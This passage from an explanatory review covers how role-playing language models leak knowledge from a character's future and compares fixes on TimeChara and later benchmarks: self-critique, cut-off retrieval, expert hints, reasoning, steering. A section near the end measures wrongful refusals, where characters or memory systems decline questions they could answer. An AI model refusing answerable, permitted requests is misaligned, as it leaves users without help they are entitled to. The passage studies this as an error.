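| Past fact, false premise | Harry, a year later | Why did Hagrid send you the Cloak? | Hagrid didn't send it |

GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, summarised each scene in a sentence and listed the characters in it. Comparing the scene's book and chapter with the character's time point then showed whether the event was in the character's past or future, and the list showed whether the character was there. Ahn and colleagues removed unclear questions by hand. Hired annotators checked 100 samples and rated 92% of the participant lists correct, so some characters are probably marked absent from scenes they attended, or present in scenes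 they missed.

### Giving the judge the answer

GPT-4 Turbo also judged the replies, giving each a 1 if it fitted what the character knew and a 0 if it didn't. Ahn and colleagues gave the model a label with the relevant facts so that it didn't have to recall them. For the Christmas morning scene, the label included the text of the scene and a note that Hermione must not claim to have been there.

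To test the labels, the researchers marked 300 replies by hand and compared their marks with those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both models agreed with the researchers much more closely when the models had the labels.

GPT-4 Turbo was often judging its own replies, so a human check matters. Two annotators marked the answers that four of the methods gave to 50 questions. GPT-4 passed 33 answers from the plain prompt and 42 from the best method, while the annotators passed an average of 31.5 and 40.5. GPT-4's marks were slightly higher, but this hardly changed the gap between methods.

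### What each method gained

The main comparison used a sample of 600 questions: 200 about the future, 100 about scenes the character missed, 100 about scenes the character attended and 200 about past facts, half of them with a false premise. Every method started from a prompt that stated the time point, prohibited mentioning later events and warned that the character probably wouldn't know about scenes they had missed. Self-correction therefore couldn't improve results just by adding a rule missing from the original prompt, as it had in some earlier experiments.

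For self-correction, Ahn and colleagues used Self-Refine, the loop of critique and rewriting, with at most three rounds. For text retrieval, they added up to six paragraphs from the books to the question. A variant with a cut-off used only paragraphs from before the character's time point. The "narrative experts" are two extra prompts that check when the scene happens and who was there. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4 Turbo's answers that passed.

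| Method | Future | Absent | Present | Past facts | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 62.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 48.5 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| Four worked examples | 47.0 | 76.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 65.3 |
| Self-Refine | 48.0 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| Text retrieval | 33.5 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 72.0 | 63.8 |
| Text retrieval with cut-off | 50.0 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
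| Narrative experts | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 67.5 | 83.3 |
| Experts and cut-off retrieval | 93.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

Self-Refine beat the plain prompt by 3.1 points, which could easily be chance. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.9 and 2.0 points. If the samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.9² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.8 points

The gain is about 1.1 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in four.

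Both methods answered the same questions, so the samples weren't independent. Self-Refine got 19 more right overall. That gain would be statistically significant if one method was right and the other wrong on about 90 questions or fewer, but the paper doesn't report how many such questions there were. Even if the gain is real, a prompt with four worked examples scored almost as high without any rewriting.

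AlignScore is an automatic measure that uses a much smaller model as the judge and compares each reply with a reference answer written by GPT-4. On this measure, neither Self-Refine (24.4) nor cut-off retrieval (24.2) improved on the plain prompt (24.6), while the narrative experts scored 31.9.

Self-Refine's largest gain was on past facts without a false premise, where accuracy rose from 74% to 82%. This was unexpected, because a critique should mainly help with leaks about the future. Self-Refine fixed only three more of the 200 future questions and none of the questions about missed scenes.

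Self-Refine's critic gave each draft 0 or 3 points for staying within the character's knowledge and 1 to 3 for personality, and the loop ended early only if the total reached 5. A draft that the critic recognised as a leak could score at most 3, so it could not end the loop early. On the 104 future questions that Self-Refine still got wrong, the critic therefore either missed the leak or kept scoring drafts below 5 until the rounds ran out.

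The paper doesn't separate these cases, but the critic may have had to judge what Harry knew without being told how old he was. Its prompt has slots for the character's name, the question and the reply but none for the time point, though the program may have supplied that elsewhere.

### Retrieval showed characters their own future

Text retrieval raised accuracy on past facts from 59.0% to 72.0% (26 more correct answers) but lowered accuracy on future questions from 46.5% to 33.5% (26 fewer). These changes cancelled out, so the small overall gain came from the other questions.

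The loss follows from how the search works. At the start of their second year, Harry and Ron take an enchanted car to Hogwarts. If an interviewer asks first-year Harry how he felt about it, the most relevant paragraphs describe the flight. The program puts them in the prompt, next to an instruction not to mention the future. *Living the Novel* warns that even a question about a character's early motives can retrieve a passage about their final act if the wording overlaps.

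Retrieval looks much better if users ask only about the past. Without the future questions, unfiltered text retrieval got 79.0% right, about the same as the narrative experts (78.8%) and more than Self-Refine (74.8%) or the plain prompt (70.8%).

The cut-off kept the whole gain on past facts and raised accuracy on future questions to 50.0%, well above unfiltered retrieval but only slightly above the plain prompt. Half of the answers to future questions still failed, even though the program supplied nothing from the future. Many of these failures must have come from knowledge the model learned in training. Some may also have come from the questions, since "Tell me your feelings when..." mentions the event, and a model could accept the premise without remembering the book.

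Zhang's 2026 experiments used overheard secrets invented for the test, so a model could learn them only from the prompt. Removing them from the prompt brought leaks down to zero. A cut-off or a graph with story time should therefore work better for an obscure novel than for *Harry Potter*, because a model will have learned less about the obscure novel in training.

Ahn and colleagues also tested whether a model is less likely to reveal events that are further in a character's future. They took 15 questions about the later part of the last *Harry Potter* book and put them to a model playing Harry or Hermione at the start of each school year. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo answered all 15 correctly when the event was at least four years away, 14 when it was one to three years away, and only seven at the start of the final year. In the main sample, however, it answered just 19 of 50 future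 questions about *Harry Potter* correctly, so distance may help mainly when the event is as famous as the end of the series.

Cut-off retrieval was 3.4 points ahead of Self-Refine overall. That gap is about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, so the experiment doesn't settle which is better.

### Checking when and where before answering

The narrative experts work before the character answers, so there is no draft to correct. The same model does every step:

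1. It identifies the book and chapter of the scene in the question. The program compares them with the character's time point.
2. If the scene comes later, the program adds a hint that the question is about the future and that the character should not answer it or mention later facts. It then skips to step 4.
3. Otherwise, the model lists everyone in the scene. If the character isn't on the list, the program adds a hint not to imply that they were there.
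4. The model answers in character, with any hint in its prompt.

When Hermione is asked about the Cloak, step 1 shows that the scene isn't in her future, step 3 shows that she wasn't in the room, and the hint leads her to say no.

This raised accuracy on future questions from 46.5% to 92.5%. The plain prompt already prohibited mentioning the future, but the model had to work out for itself that the rule applied to this question while also trying to sound like Harry. Asked separately, GPT-4 Turbo correctly placed 83.5% of the future scenes after the character's time point. If it always obeyed the hint, and did as well as with the plain prompt on the scenes it misplaced, its accuracy would be

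83.5% + 16.5% × 0.465 ≈ 91.2%

This is close to the actual result, so the separate question about timing can explain nearly all of the gain.

In the version with retrieval, the two checks receive all six paragraphs, including any from later in the story, which help to date the scene and identify who was there. The program then removes the later paragraphs before the character answers, or all six if the scene is in the character's future. With retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 84% of absences instead of 76%, and its accuracy on past facts rose from 67.5% to 74.5%. The overall gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

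Errors in the checks can make characters deny events they experienced. GPT-4 Turbo mistook 5.5% of past scenes for future ones, and a hint based on that mistake can lead Ron to deny knowing about something he saw. The effect was clearest with GPT-4o, whose accuracy on scenes the character attended fell from 90% to 83%. False premises also remained difficult, because a question can misstate a scene the character did attend. Even the best method accepted or mishandled 36 of 100 such questions.

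The hints helped less in weaker models, as the overall scores show:

| Model | Plain prompt | Cut-off retrieval | Narrative experts | Experts and cut-off retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 69.5% | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.7% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.2% | 51.8% | 56.3% | 60.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 65.7% |

With retrieved text, GPT-3.5 recognised 89.5% of future scenes but answered only 46.0% of the future questions correctly, so it often failed to use what it had recognised. Mistral had trouble earlier, in recognising the scenes, and identified only 30.5% of future scenes without retrieved text. The experts also lowered the characters' personality scores.

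### What the comparison leaves out

TimeChara retrieved text, so its results don't show how well a knowledge graph would have done. A graph that recorded who was in each scene might have helped most with questions about scenes the character was absent from, where text retrieval raised accuracy only from 75% to 81%. Ahn and colleagues also ran Self-Refine only on GPT-4 Turbo and never gave its critic the retrieved paragraphs. The Self-Refine results therefore apply to a critic working from memory, and other experiments suggest that critics do better with evidence.

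The choice of characters also limits how much retrieval could help. All 14 are central figures in famous series, so the model seldom lacked the facts. When Ahn and colleagues classified 199 of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers by hand, 103 revealed events from the character's future, 29 were mistakes about who was present and only 14 were invented details. Questions about a minor character such as Padma Patil would probably have produced a different mix of errors. In RoleKE-Bench, which tested knowledge of specific memories, text retrieval helped far more than plain self-reflection.

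### Later tests

There appears to be no published rerun of TimeChara's questions on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested TimeChara's expert hints on six newer models. Its benchmark presents a character with the same situation at different stages of a novel and scores how well the behaviour fits each stage. With the hints, overall scores stayed within 0.7 points out of 100 of those with the plain prompt. Text retrieval with a cut-off raised the scores by 2.0 to 5.5 points.

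The hints may still prevent leaks, which *ArcANE* doesn't count. Many of its situations never happen in the novel, so there is no scene to place in time and no list of people present. A description of how the character had changed up to that chapter helped more than retrieval or the hints. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 52.4 to 62.4, compared with 56.7 with retrieval and 52.1 with the hints.

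There also appears to be no study comparing graph retrieval with self-reflection on the same characters. Tang and colleagues tested a graph-based method, HippoRAG, but no self-critique. Their results suggest that an unfiltered graph leaks much as text does, because HippoRAG reduced correct refusals almost as sharply as text retrieval did. With RAPTOR, which organises the text into layers of summaries, GPT-5 mini declined only 8.7% of the questions it should have declined.

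Zhang's study has the closest recent equivalent to the missing comparison, although it uses short scenes instead of novels. Zhang had six models filter out what the character couldn't perceive before answering, and compared this with a program that did the filtering for them. The models often removed too much. When characters were allowed to read a private message, self-filtering made them 41.2 percentage points less likely to use it, while the program's filtering made them 3.3 points less likely. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, reduced one remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who understood Japanese.

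Longer reasoning, which gives a model a chance to check itself, had mixed effects on the same kind of leak. When the character couldn't hear the speech, it cut Qwen3.8-27B's leaks from 73 to 18 points. When the speech was in a language the character didn't know, it raised GLM-4.7-Flash's leaks from 63 to 89 points, but a higher effort setting cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's leaks from 26 to 3.

In longer stories, models also still reveal plot details too early. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes a narrator in a *Toy Story* game that was supposed to keep Buzz Lightyear secret until Woody met him. The narrator wrote that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear". This is true but gives away the name, so a critic that checked only for false claims would have missed it.

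A direct test would give one model the same questions under four conditions: a plain prompt, a graph with a cut-off, self-critique, and both together. It would need a much larger sample than the 600 questions that Ahn and colleagues used to limit the cost of judging. With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gain would require about 4,000 questions per method, and TimeChara has more than twice that many.

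## What the fixes cost in voice, refusals and speed

On TimeChara, expert hints combined with cut-off retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 23 points, but its replies matched their characters' personalities a little less well. Ahn and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate this match from 1 to 7, and GPT-4o's average fell from 6.26 to 6.05, a drop about four times its standard error. The averages for the other three models they tested fell by between 0.14 and 0.28.

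### How much of the voice is lost

Ahn and colleagues offer two explanations. Characters given the hints more often say they don't know something, which leaves less room for personality. The judge also seems to rate characters higher when they reveal information, whether or not they should know it.

When an interviewer asks first-year Harry about his later trip in the enchanted car, the reference answer begins, "Oh, I don't really know what you're talking about." The question's personality label describes Harry as selfless and loyal to his friends, but a correct reply gives him little chance to show either trait. The judge may also give higher scores to replies that reveal future events. GPT-4 Turbo got its highest personality score, 6.55, with unfiltered text retrieval, the method whose replies most often revealed such events.

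A rough calculation suggests that most of the loss could be an artefact of scoring. With the hints and retrieval, GPT-4o got about 114 more answers right on questions about future events and missed scenes. If those answers caused the whole drop across the 600 questions, each scored lower by

0.21 × 600 ÷ 114 ≈ 1.1 points

That is plausible when a short denial replaces a lively spoiler. But the main results give only one personality score for all 600 questions, so the hints may also have made the character less lively when answering about things it remembers. Comparing personality scores on only the questions that both versions answered correctly would show whether this happened.

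Even if the scoring exaggerates the loss, a character who keeps saying "I don't know" in the same words is dull. ReverieMem, the system from Tang and colleagues that lists who knows each fact, prompts the model to admit ignorance in the character's own voice. It also stores several patterns of behaviour for each character, such as Inspector Lestrade "in cautious deference to Holmes", with sample lines from the book. A language model picks a new pattern when the character's mood changes, so Holmes can shout with excitement over an experiment and turn coolly analytical a moment later.

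In story-writing tests, ReverieMem won 78.9% of comparisons with BookWorld, an earlier system that builds characters from novels. The tests evaluated the whole system, so they don't show how much the patterns contributed. Sample lines should also help with the flat style that Pal and Traum found when they gave GPT-4o only triples.

Self-Refine left GPT-4 Turbo's personality score unchanged at 6.44. Its critic rates personality as well as knowledge, which may have protected the voice.

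### What longer reasoning does to a character

Boundary checks and critiques make a model reason more before it replies, and many recent models already do so by default. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the extra reasoning affects role-play. It put 20 characters, half established and half newly invented, into group chats with people from novels. GPT-4.1 compared each reply with one it had written itself, and a reply earned points only if it was at least as good. A model that tied with GPT-4.1 every time would score 16.7 out of 100.

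Each table cell gives the result without reasoning and then with it. The hallucination rates cover established characters only. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, while the others can switch reasoning on or off.

| Model | Role-play score, English | Hallucination, English | Role-play score, Chinese | Hallucination, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.4 → 14.0 | 6.9% → 8.5% | 45.6 → 52.4 | 5.3% → 10.0% |
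| Qwen3-32B | 14.8 → 27.3 | 6.7% → 13.7% | 63.1 → 69.1 | 3.3% → 9.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.8 → 31.7 | 6.3% → 13.2% | 60.0 → 69.3 | 5.8% → 6.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.2 → 36.5 | 3.7% → 3.9% | 44.0 → 46.3 | 4.5% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 21.5 → 36.5 | 4.5% → 8.0% | 36.8 → 73.4 | 8.8% → 3.1% |

Reasoning improved the role-play score every time, but it made all three Qwen3 models hallucinate more. Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to bolder replies and extended thinking. But Claude and DeepSeek hallucinated less in Chinese with reasoning, and Claude's English rates with and without reasoning differ by about one reply in 539. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had both the best English role-play score (44.0) and the lowest English hallucination rate for established characters (1.9%).

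The rates probably miss some errors, such as invented memories that GPT-4.1 didn't detect. GPT-4.1 compared each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and a second model counted a hallucination only if GPT-4.1's comments mentioned one both times.

Reasoning helped established characters more than invented ones. With Qwen3-8B in English, it raised the score of established characters from 13.5 to 17.0 but lowered that of invented ones from 13.4 to 10.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws more on what the model learned in training than on the description in the prompt. If so, reasoning could make a knowledge graph less effective, because the graph's facts reach the model only through the prompt.

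In an earlier study, *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) tested 17 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four of six role-playing benchmarks and raise them on the other two. When they examined cases in which reasoning had hurt Qwen2.5 7B's performance, they found two main causes: the model focused on the problem and neglected the role, and its language became formal and orderly.

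Their own example is less convincing. When Jack Sparrow is told that his boat has been stolen, the model without reasoning has him insist that it is only "temporarily misplaced". With reasoning, he decides to steal her back, which many readers would like just as much. Several of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or count words shared with a reference reply, which may explain why the results differ from FURINA's. The reasoning models they tested, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are also old now.

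### Training a model to reason in role

A model can also learn to reason as the character. In *Thinking in Character*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from ReverieMem's, first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate a reasoning model's role-play, including its thoughts. They then made it think longer by inserting words such as "wait" where it would have stopped.

The longer thinking raised the CharacterBench score for respecting the limits of the character's knowledge from 3.59 to 3.93. But it lowered the scores for memory, from 3.81 to 2.59, and for consistency with the character's attributes, from 4.14 to 2.58.

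Their remedy, role-aware reasoning (RAR), changes the kind of thinking the model learns:

1. A large reasoning model thinks through each reply from the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motivation. The small model learns from these thoughts.
2. The small model then learns from good and bad examples of style. Factual thinking is good in a scene that calls for analysis and bad in a storytelling scene. Thinking from the character's knowledge is good in storytelling and bad in analysis.

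RAR scored 3.85 on knowledge limits and 3.99 on memory, so it kept most of the benefit of longer thinking and avoided the damage.

Several of the same researchers went further in *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model with rewards. Before replying, the model has to state which of ten aspects of the character, such as knowledge, emotion or worldview, matter at that moment, and describe them. It earns rewards for matching labelled answers and for replies that share words with a reference.

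| CharacterBench score, Qwen2.5 7B | Untrained | RAR | Character-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3.94 | 4.06 | 4.44 |
| Accuracy of facts | 2.36 | 2.59 | 2.69 |
| Limits of knowledge | 3.80 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Human-likeness | 3.12 | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Average of all 13 scores | 3.73 | 3.74 | 3.83 |

Both methods made replies more accurate and slightly less human. Character-R1's 650 training examples came from CharacterBench, which may give it an advantage on that benchmark. But it also led on SocialBench, which it hadn't trained on, scoring 0.769 against 0.751 for RAR and 0.727 for the untrained model. Both methods require training, so a developer who uses a closed model can only approximate them by asking the model to think about the character's knowledge and mood before it answers.

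### Facts that don't belong in the conversation

Models tend to use whatever the prompt contains. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) gives the example of a character who is asked about knitting, her favourite hobby, and brings up her tattoo, which is in her profile but irrelevant to the question. Shin and colleagues suspect that models treat background details as instructions because training teaches them to satisfy every condition in a prompt.

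Shin and colleagues gave four models different parts of the same character profiles and scored how much the replies overused the profile details. When the conversation touched on something in the profile, overuse averaged 0.753 with only the relevant details in the prompt and 0.859 with the full profile. Adding just one irrelevant detail raised it to 0.817, more than half of that increase.

They then tried several remedies on Llama 3.1, using short profiles from PersonaChat and longer descriptions from MBTI-S2Conv. Lower scores are better.

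| Method | Overuse, short profiles | Overuse, longer profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Self-Refine | 0.913 | 0.848 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.867 | 0.819 |
| Steering | 0.743 | 0.722 |

Self-Refine barely helped. A critic that checks whether each statement is true has no grounds to flag the tattoo, and even one that checks for relevance may have the same habit as the model.

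Steering changes the model's activations. Shin and colleagues ran the model on each prompt twice, once with the full profile and once with only the relevant details, and averaged the difference in activations. Subtracting that average while the model replies makes it less likely to use the irrelevant details.

The overuse score is a weak guide by itself because it had almost no correlation with human judgements (−0.03). The new measure from Shin and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.09. Direct comparisons are better evidence. With short profiles, people judged the use of the profile more appropriate with steering than with the plain prompt in 76% of comparisons. Self-Refine with steering won 66% of comparisons against Self-Refine alone.

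These experiments used profile details, not facts retrieved from a novel, but irrelevant search results seem to have a similar effect. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave models a search tool and questions that the tool couldn't answer. When the models answered anyway, 65% of their answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage.

Steering requires access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models don't offer. A simpler remedy is to put fewer facts in the prompt, drop weak matches and allow the search to return nothing. This doesn't specify how the model should respond to an empty result.

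### When a character refuses too much

A boundary check marks certain questions as ones the character shouldn't answer, so a false alarm can make the character say "I don't know" about something it remembers. Even a check with a low false-alarm rate can cause many wrong refusals if users rarely ask questions the character shouldn't answer.

Suppose five of every 100 questions concern the character's future. On TimeChara, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 83.5% of future scenes and mistook 5.5% of past scenes for future ones. At those rates, the model would flag about four of the five future questions and five of the other 95. It would be right 94% of the time, yet more than half of the resulting refusals would be wrong. The problem looks smaller on TimeChara because a third of the test questions concern the future.

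ReverieMem's results show that a character can seem careful only because it knows very little. Without its graph of facts, the system declined 93.1% of the questions it should decline, but correctly answered only 10.8% of those the character could answer. Without its scene summaries, it correctly answered 79.6% of the answerable questions but declined only 47.0% of those it should decline. Because the misses on answerable questions include wrong answers as well as refusals, the wrongful refusal rate is at most 31.9% for the full system and 89.2% without the facts, and may be much lower in both cases.

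The direct counts of wrong refusals come from studies outside role-play. *REMem* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about long past conversations. Graphiti, a graph-based memory, declined 954 questions, about 583 of them wrongly. The REMem system declined 344, about 92 of them wrongly, but it declined only 56.8% of the questions it should have, compared with 83.6% for Graphiti. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) mentions a version of Llama 3.1 that hallucinated least when it answered but refused more than half of the questions it could have answered.

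The effect of an empty search also depends on the model. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 83.7% of unanswerable questions when the search tool returned an explicit refusal, up from 24.4%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. All the questions were unanswerable, so the study doesn't measure wrong refusals. But a model that follows the tool's refusals so readily would probably also decline when the search had missed the right entry.

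A second search before the character gives up, like ReverieMem's follow-up questions, should prevent some of these mistakes. If no stored fact answers a question about the character's attitudes, a method like AMADEUS can infer a reply.

### Model calls and waiting time

Each extra check adds calls to a language model, which cost money and can delay the reply. The table gives the number of calls for one reply. It also gives the number of steps that must run one after another, because independent checks can run at the same time.

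| Method | Model calls | Successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1 | 1 |
| Graph retrieval, search only | 1 | 1 |
| Graph retrieval with RoleRAG's boundary check | 3 | 3 |
| One round of critique and rewriting | 3 | 3 |
| RoleFact's statement-by-statement check | 39 | 5 |

The search itself doesn't count as a call, and neither does building the graph. For RoleRAG, the count assumes that the model lists and labels the entities in one call. For RoleFact, it assumes a draft with six statements, three of which the retrieved passages support, and ten votes from memory on each of the others:

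1 draft + 1 split + 6 checks against passages + 3 × 10 votes + 1 rewrite = 39

If one prompt covered all six statements and the model voted once, the total would fall to five calls, but there would no longer be a threshold to adjust. When the first critique finds nothing wrong, no rewrite is needed and the process takes two calls. Three full rounds of critique and rewriting take seven. TimeChara's expert hints take two calls for a question about the future and three for any other.

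Few papers report delays. Ahn and colleagues list added delay and cost among the limitations of their hints. Pal and Traum, who give the clearest timings, found that a long prompt delayed replies by more than three seconds without any extra calls.

Critique also delays the first word the user sees. With plain prompting, the user can read the reply as the model writes it, but critique requires the program to hide the draft until the check is finished. If the draft and the critique each took three seconds, the user would wait six seconds before the final version began to appear.

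Some of this work can happen before the conversation. When ReverieMem builds its graph, it records who knows each fact, so filtering the facts needs no extra model call. The system still makes at least three calls to plan its searches, draw a conclusion and write the reply. A smaller model could do the checking with less compute, but MARA did worse when its fact critic ran on a weaker model. For a character who chats in real time, it may be better to filter facts in advance and save the full check for the riskiest questions.
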